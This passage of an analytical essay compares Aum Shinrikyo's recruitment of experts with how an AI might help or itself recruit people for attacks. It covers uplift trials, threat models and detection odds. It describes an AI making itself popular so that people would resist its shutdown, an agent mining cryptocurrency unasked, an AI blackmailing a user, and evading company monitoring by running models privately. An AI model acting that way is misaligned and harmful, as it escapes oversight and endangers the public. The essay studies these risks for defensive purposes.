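Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, a difference far too small to be evidence that AI helped or hindered them. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and participants with AI thought the AI was less helpful at the end than they had in the second week.

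With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. People with AI got further on average, and more of them than of those without it reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduced chance of success) to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 had no dramatic effect, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

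One possible explanation is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice also contributed. They re-examined one task in which participants planned on a computer before doing any work by hand. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as making the main planning decision correctly, and only 12 of them completed the task. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt.

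The success rate for the manual work could therefore be as high as 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent that the original count implies. The 29 may already have been more capable than the others, so better advice would not necessarily have helped everyone as much. Still, lack of manual skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, and expect future trials to find a larger benefit.

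In a newer trial, the AI company Reflection tested whether its Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than a competing model, Kimi K3, did. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because the trial was small, one participant's result was very different from the rest, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Comparing two models also can't show how much either helps beyond what the internet alone provides. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials of more capable models.

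All three trials studied novices, but most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more concerned about trained people. A trained person can ask better questions and is more likely to notice a wrong answer. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine a year, yet biological attacks remain very rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon".

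## Where these precedents understate and overstate an AI's reach

Aum, the Rajneeshees, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State all found people with useful training but held on to them in different ways. Aum's second row in the table covers the people it used outside its communes.

| Group | Who supplied the expertise | What held them | What the group gained | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum's weapons workers | Scientists and doctors who had already joined | Belief, obedience and, for some, shared guilt | Sarin, but no working biological weapon | Chemical residue, a fingerprint from a kidnapping, later confessions |
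| Aum's outside helpers | Soldiers, company employees, contractors | Belief, pay or ignorance | Entry to buildings, a warning of the police raid, supplies | A laptop left at a break-in, arrests after the subway attack |
| Rajneeshees | A nurse and a laboratory technician | Loyalty and obedience, with ignorance among other clinic staff | Illness in 751 people | A quarrel between the leaders |
| Al-Qaeda | A microbiologist, a trusted member with a science degree, two retired nuclear scientists | Belief or money, in unclear proportions | No weapon it is known to have used | The invasion of Afghanistan, captured papers, interrogations |
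| Islamic State | Residents of captured territory, foreign volunteers | Salaries, belief, probably fear | Mustard for repeated attacks | Its own attacks, captured staff, payroll records |

These groups mostly gave the work to people they already trusted or controlled, and none of them fell because a stranger reported an offer. The closest case is probably the Zygo Corporation, which contacted the American export authorities about Aum's order for a laser instrument, but Aum lost only the sale. These groups hardly tried approaching large numbers of strangers, so their history is a poor guide to how many would go to the police if an AI did so.

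### Aum in writing on AI risk

Writers on AI risk usually cite Aum to show that some people want to kill on a large scale and might use AI to do it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, begins its chapter on malicious use with the subway attack and argues that when many people can use a dangerous technology, one malicious or reckless person is enough to cause a disaster. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and they expect the risk of a catastrophic engineered pandemic to grow in proportion to that number, so if AI assistants made a hundred times as many people capable, the risk would be a hundred times greater. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also starts from Aum, and concludes that similar groups with AI assistance could do far more damage.

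The risk would grow in proportion to the number of capable people only if the newly capable were as likely to attack as today's experts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that they would be more likely. He argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that people who have one tend to lack the other. Someone who could make a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, a stable personality and a promising career to lose. His exceptions are Aum; the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who posted bombs for nearly two decades; and the researcher whom investigators blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001. He fears that AI could give a "disturbed loner" the skills of a trained virologist.

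Amodei argues that if an attack takes great skill, those who succeed will be skilled, even if most people who want to kill are not. This is his reply to the objection that many terrorists are in fact well educated. His point about selection is sound, and it fits how few of Japan's scientists and doctors worked on Aum's weapons.

Aum's scientists had no wish to kill when they joined and came to accept killing over several years in the group, so Aum is also an example of skilled people acquiring a motive. AI could conceivably contribute by teaching violent people or by persuading trained ones. Amodei discusses persuasion mainly as something a government might use on its population.

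Amodei also mistakenly calls Endo the leader of Aum in a footnote. Endo ran the biological program, but Asahara, who had no scientific training, decided whether it continued. Treating Endo as the leader makes Aum's failure look like only a lack of expertise, when the program also lasted as long as it did because Asahara could not judge Endo's claims.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that people who could use AI to build a weapon may never try. The work would take months, and most disturbed individuals lack the patience. David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism because they are busy. Amodei answers that ideological terrorists are often patient. Aum's history supports this, since its members kept working for five years despite repeated failures and accidents.

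### A group that uses an AI and an AI that recruits

In these scenarios, people decide to attack and an AI helps them. An AI could also do the recruiting itself, either because a user told it to or because it had gone beyond its instructions. Hendrycks and colleagues treat AIs that escape human control as a separate danger from malicious use, and Amodei makes the same distinction.

Aum is direct evidence for the case of a human group that uses an AI. Such a group would still need a leader who wanted to kill, loyal members, money and somewhere to work. The AI would replace specialists the group could not find or did not dare to ask. Aum's leaders could have asked an AI the questions they could not put to a bacteriologist without giving themselves away. But they would have had to worry about who could read the conversations. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) points out that courts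 can order companies to preserve chat logs. A group that ran an open-source model on its own computers would have less reason to worry about this.

Aum is only an analogy for an AI that recruits people. The recruits might resemble Aum's members, but the AI would have none of Asahara's needs or weaknesses, and it might already have the technical knowledge he lacked. Amodei notes briefly that AIs could manipulate or pay large numbers of people to do physical work for them.

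In a thought experiment by Krook, a user asks an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, to make a lot of money. The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hires people to run it and invents a fringe religion to inspire them. One of Krook's real examples is an experimental agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during its training. The incident shows that an agent can start an illicit activity without being asked, but this agent recruited nobody.

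*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an essay posted on an internet forum, describes how an AI that is good at influencing people but still easy to switch off might build a following. Such an AI could gain by making itself popular first, so that many people would object to a shutdown. Its followers would range from true believers to opportunists, and it would have a different message for each. The author is very uncertain about this scenario and accepts that it depends on AI staying at an intermediate level of ability for a long time and on one system being far ahead of the others.

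Aum's early history gives this idea some support, because its members campaigned successfully for the legal protection of a registered religion. But its growth also turned hundreds of families against it, and a movement around an AI would probably make enemies in much the same way.

A person hired online for a small job usually can't tell whether the offer comes from a human, a human using an AI, or an AI acting alone. The police might not know at first either. They would look for different things in each case, since they can question a human organiser, who may have accomplices, while an AI leaves records on somebody's computers.

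### What an AI could do that Asahara could not

Asahara could talk to only a few people at a time, so as Aum grew he relied more on lieutenants, who competed with one another and exaggerated their results. An AI model can hold thousands of conversations at once. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a reply to Amodei, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that a person can be in only one place and has to work with others who have their own interests. Copies of one AI would not have these limits, and he expects advanced ones to coordinate almost perfectly.

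When converts are rare, a recruiter who talks to a hundred people will almost certainly find none, while one who talks to a million may find several. But the company that runs a model can search all the model's conversations for the same suspicious pattern, which nobody could do with Asahara's private talks. That safeguard disappears if the recruiter runs a model privately.

An AI could also adapt to each person. It could offer Hirose a purpose in life and Tsuchiya an explanation of his strange experiences, without requiring both to accept the same doctrine. In experiments, personal details have added little to a chatbot's persuasiveness. Amodei expects that much more powerful models could "essentially" brainwash many people, perhaps most, if they influenced them over months or years, but no experiment has come near those conditions.

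Tailored messages would also have a drawback. Aum's members believed its doctrine partly because the people around them did. Recruits who had each heard a different doctrine would find the contradictions as soon as they met. An AI could keep them apart, but then they would have no fellow believers to reassure them. The forum essay's solution is a single set of symbols that people can interpret differently, which some religions and political parties already have.

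The biggest difference may be that an AI could bring its own expertise, whereas Aum depended on having a chemist like Tsuchiya among its believers. An AI with enough knowledge of chemistry or biology would need people for physical work and access more than for their expertise, and far more people can carry a parcel or open a laboratory door than can plan the laboratory work. A useful recruit might then be someone like the Mitsubishi researcher, whose part in the burglary was to let a soldier into the building.

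How far AI can already replace an expert is in dispute. Amodei writes that Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements suggested its models might double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The laboratory trial with novices that summer found no clear benefit, but it was too small to rule out a doubling. Amodei expects future models to guide an average person through months of difficult work, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer.

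Aum's factory failed even with Tsuchiya there to advise, which is a reason to doubt how much an AI could achieve by giving instructions from a distance. The AI would depend on what its helpers noticed and how honestly they described it.

Aum's leaders used unwitting participants, and an AI could probably find such people more easily. Krook describes how an agent with a payment card could divide a crime into legal errands and hire a different person for each through freelance sites such as Fiverr or Upwork. A newer site, RentAHuman, was built for AI agents to hire people. In February 2026 one agent used it to look for someone to hand its user a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. Some of the site's users call it a scam, so it is better evidence that such a service can be built than that it works well.

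In 2017 two women fatally attacked Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, with a nerve agent at Kuala Lumpur airport, apparently believing it was harmless. They said men had paid them to take part in a television prank. Malaysia released the second woman in May 2019, after prosecutors had dropped the murder charge (DW's *Kim Jong Nam killing suspect freed* (2019)). The women had a reason to claim ignorance, but they are unlikely to have handled the nerve agent with so little protection if they had known what it was. The plot still required expertise, because someone else had to supply the poison. The organisers also dealt with the women in person.

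Iran's recruitment of Israelis through Telegram is closer to what an AI could do, because the handlers stay abroad and communicate in writing. According to New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran*, most of those arrested thought they were answering real job offers. One was told to buy and photograph a packet of cigarettes, and another to film a hotel lobby. Nearly all earned a few hundred dollars at most.

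None of these recruits had access to classified information, which suggests that cheap, anonymous offers mostly attract people with little to give. A helper's ignorance also limits what he can do. Someone can run an errand without knowing its purpose, but a person who follows detailed laboratory instructions for weeks will probably start to wonder what they are for. A recruiter could invent a purpose, as Murai did for Tsuchiya, but the helper would then be less able to notice when something had gone wrong.

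An AI might also have better technical judgement than Asahara. A competent adviser would have asked for proof that Endo's bacteria were dangerous and doubted that Aum could build a factory for tonnes of sarin. Manheim told Transformer that Aum could have killed many more people on the subway if its members had planned the attack better. Jasper Götting, a biosecurity researcher, thinks this kind of planning gets too little attention because most tests of AI focus on laboratory work. But in March 1995 Aum's members were short of time as well as knowledge.

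A human group would benefit from an AI's judgement only if its leader listened. Murai, for example, ignored Takizawa's correct warning about a fire. Transformer reports that in tests by Google and Anthropic, models generally helped experts work faster but confused novices, partly through flattery and poor strategic judgement. Asahara already had lieutenants who told him what he wanted to hear. An AI acting on its own would not need to convince a leader, so Aum's failures are less reassuring in that case.

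### What an AI would lack

Aum controlled where its renunciates lived, how long they slept and whom they saw. A chatbot can't do any of this. Its user still has colleagues and relatives, who may notice a change and object. A chatbot could replace the recorded sermons Nakagawa heard in his cell, but a person would still have to lock the listener in.

This matters less for joining a group than for staying in it. Murai and Hirose became interested in Aum by reading, while living ordinary lives, and joined the commune later. Some people are also isolated before they talk to a chatbot. Chail formed his plan to kill the Queen without a commune or fellow believers, and Krook argues that a human who had encouraged him as his chatbot did would probably have been guilty as an accessory. But Chail already had his plan when he told the chatbot about it, so his case does not show that a chatbot can replace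 a commune for someone who has no wish to kill.

Aum's leaders were also bound by crimes they had committed together. A recruit who works alone for an AI has no accomplice to watch him and can stop replying. He can also lie to it, as Alma Peralta lied to the Rajneeshees' leaders.

A recruiter can get some of the same hold over people from a distance by threatening to publish messages and photographs that show what they have done. Krook mentions an experiment in which an AI system threatened to reveal a user's affair. Iran's handlers asked for photographs and recordings, which proved that a task was done and incriminated the person who did it. Blackmail is a weaker bond than Aum's, though, because a frightened recruit may decide that confessing to a small offence is safer than committing a serious one.

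The time over which trust builds is harder to compare. Aum's scientists and doctors had about two years or more to watch Asahara and other members before they had anything to do with weapons. Someone who writes to a chatbot every day may come to trust it over a similar period. But the company can end the relationship by changing or withdrawing the model, and OpenAI has restricted access to GPT-4o, to which some users were strongly attached.

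Spies have shown that trust can grow through written messages. *Covert Connections*, an article by US Air Force officer Lisenbee about espionage on LinkedIn, describes an Air Force security specialist who corresponded for five years with Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean working for Chinese intelligence. The specialist recommended Yeo on the site in at least eight categories, which made him look more credible to others. Kevin Mallory, a retired CIA officer whom Chinese intelligence first contacted through LinkedIn, realised who his contacts were and still agreed to spy for them.

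Both men were useful for what they knew or whom they could vouch for, as a technical insider would be. But Mallory also travelled to Shanghai to meet his contacts, so his case is weaker evidence of what messages alone can achieve. Selling secrets is also easier to justify to oneself than helping to kill strangers.

Authorities are now far more alert than the Japanese police were before 1995. Japan still watches Aum's successors despite what the Council on Foreign Relations describes as years of inactivity. Intelligence agencies have also begun to warn people about online recruiters. In November 2025 Britain's security service, MI5, told members of parliament that Chinese agents were using LinkedIn for "outreach at scale", according to PBS's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns* (2025). In June 2026 agencies from five countries published similar advice in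 NZSIS's *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin*.

These warnings are mainly for people with state secrets, and a chemist at a paint company may never see one. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues more broadly that defence planners think about hostile states and human groups but have not prepared for an AI acting on its own, which might be impossible to threaten or deter. Suppliers are not always alert either. Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 companies that make genetic material to order filled a request containing part of a dangerous virus. When he wrote in January 2026, American law did not require them to check such orders.

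### The chance that nobody reports

A recruiter who contacts many people risks one of them telling the police. If each of n people independently reports the approach with probability q, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − q)^n.

| Chance that one person reports (q) | People approached (n) | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | about 5% |
| 0.1% | 300 | about 74% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 37% |
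| 0.1% | 10,000 | less than 0.01% |

Talking to thousands of people is therefore a weakness as well as a strength. Even if 999 people in 1,000 would say nothing, a recruiter who approached 10,000 would almost certainly be reported. Asahara asked only a few trusted followers, which limited the skills he could draw on but protected him from being reported.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because people who receive similar messages tend to react in similar ways. Suppose a recruiter's story is equally likely to be so convincing that nobody reports it or poor enough that 2 percent of people do. The average value of q is still 1 percent, but the chance that none of 300 people reports it is now about 50 percent instead of 5. Contact between the people approached can make a report more likely, because two colleagues may each think a message is harmless until they discover that they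 both received it.

An approach that looks innocent lowers q because the person sees nothing to report. Lisenbee describes how an agent of Chinese intelligence placed a fake job advertisement and received more than 400 CVs, about 90 percent of them from American military and government personnel with security clearances. The applicants thought the job was real, so they had no reason to call the police. But someone asked by a stranger to help make a poison would understand the request at once.

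Requests can't keep looking innocent if the recruiter eventually needs something suspicious. According to IBTimes UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran*, Iran's handlers typically started with small jobs, then asked recruits to watch military sites and, in some cases, openly asked for assassinations. With each step, q, the chance that a given person reports the request, rises for those who are left. If 20 people each have a 5 percent chance of reporting a request, the chance that all of them stay silent is only about 36 percent, almost the same as for 1,000 people at 0.1 percent.

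A recruiter who needs only one person can stop when someone agrees. If each person asked agrees with probability c and reports the request with probability q, the chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it is c/(c + q). For a harmless-looking errand that half of people would accept and one in 1,000 would report, the chance is 99.8 percent. For help with a mass killing, to which perhaps one person in 100,000 would agree, it is about 1 percent even if only one in 1,000 would report the request. The second figure is probably too high, since far more than one in 1,000 would surely report such a request. Someone who agrees may also change his mind and go to the police.

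Nobody seems to have measured q. MI5's director general has spoken of more than 10,000 disguised approaches by foreign spies on professional networking sites, according to the University of Portsmouth, and Lisenbee cites a German estimate of more than 10,000 people approached in 2017. These totals can't give a rate because they leave out the approaches that the agencies missed, and there may be many. In The Times of Israel's *Ashkelon man indicted for allegedly spying for Iran*, an Israeli official claims that at least ten pupils at one secondary school admitted to being in contact with Iranians online. If so, most had presumably told nobody until someone asked.

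A report also has to reach someone who acts on it. Contractors with American security clearances filed more than 26,000 reports of suspicious contacts in the 2022 fiscal year, and investigators can't have followed up all of them equally well. The complaints in Kameido did not lead anyone to Aum's anthrax program. If each person approached had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, and only one report in ten led to a serious investigation, a recruiter who approached 300 people would have about a 74 percent chance of avoiding one. Agencies could therefore make recruitment riskier by connecting the reports they already receive, even if people reported no more often.

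Exposure harms some recruiters more than others. The police could arrest Asahara and search his laboratories, but when a recruit is caught, Iran's handlers can look for another. The Jerusalem Post reported that Israel's security agency, the Shin Bet, counted 120 foiled incidents of Iranian spying and 25 people indicted in 2025, but also five times as many plots as the year before. An AI running on private computers abroad would be similarly hard to stop. One that depends on a company's data centre would be in a position more like Asahara's, because the company could switch it off once somebody recognised what it was doing.
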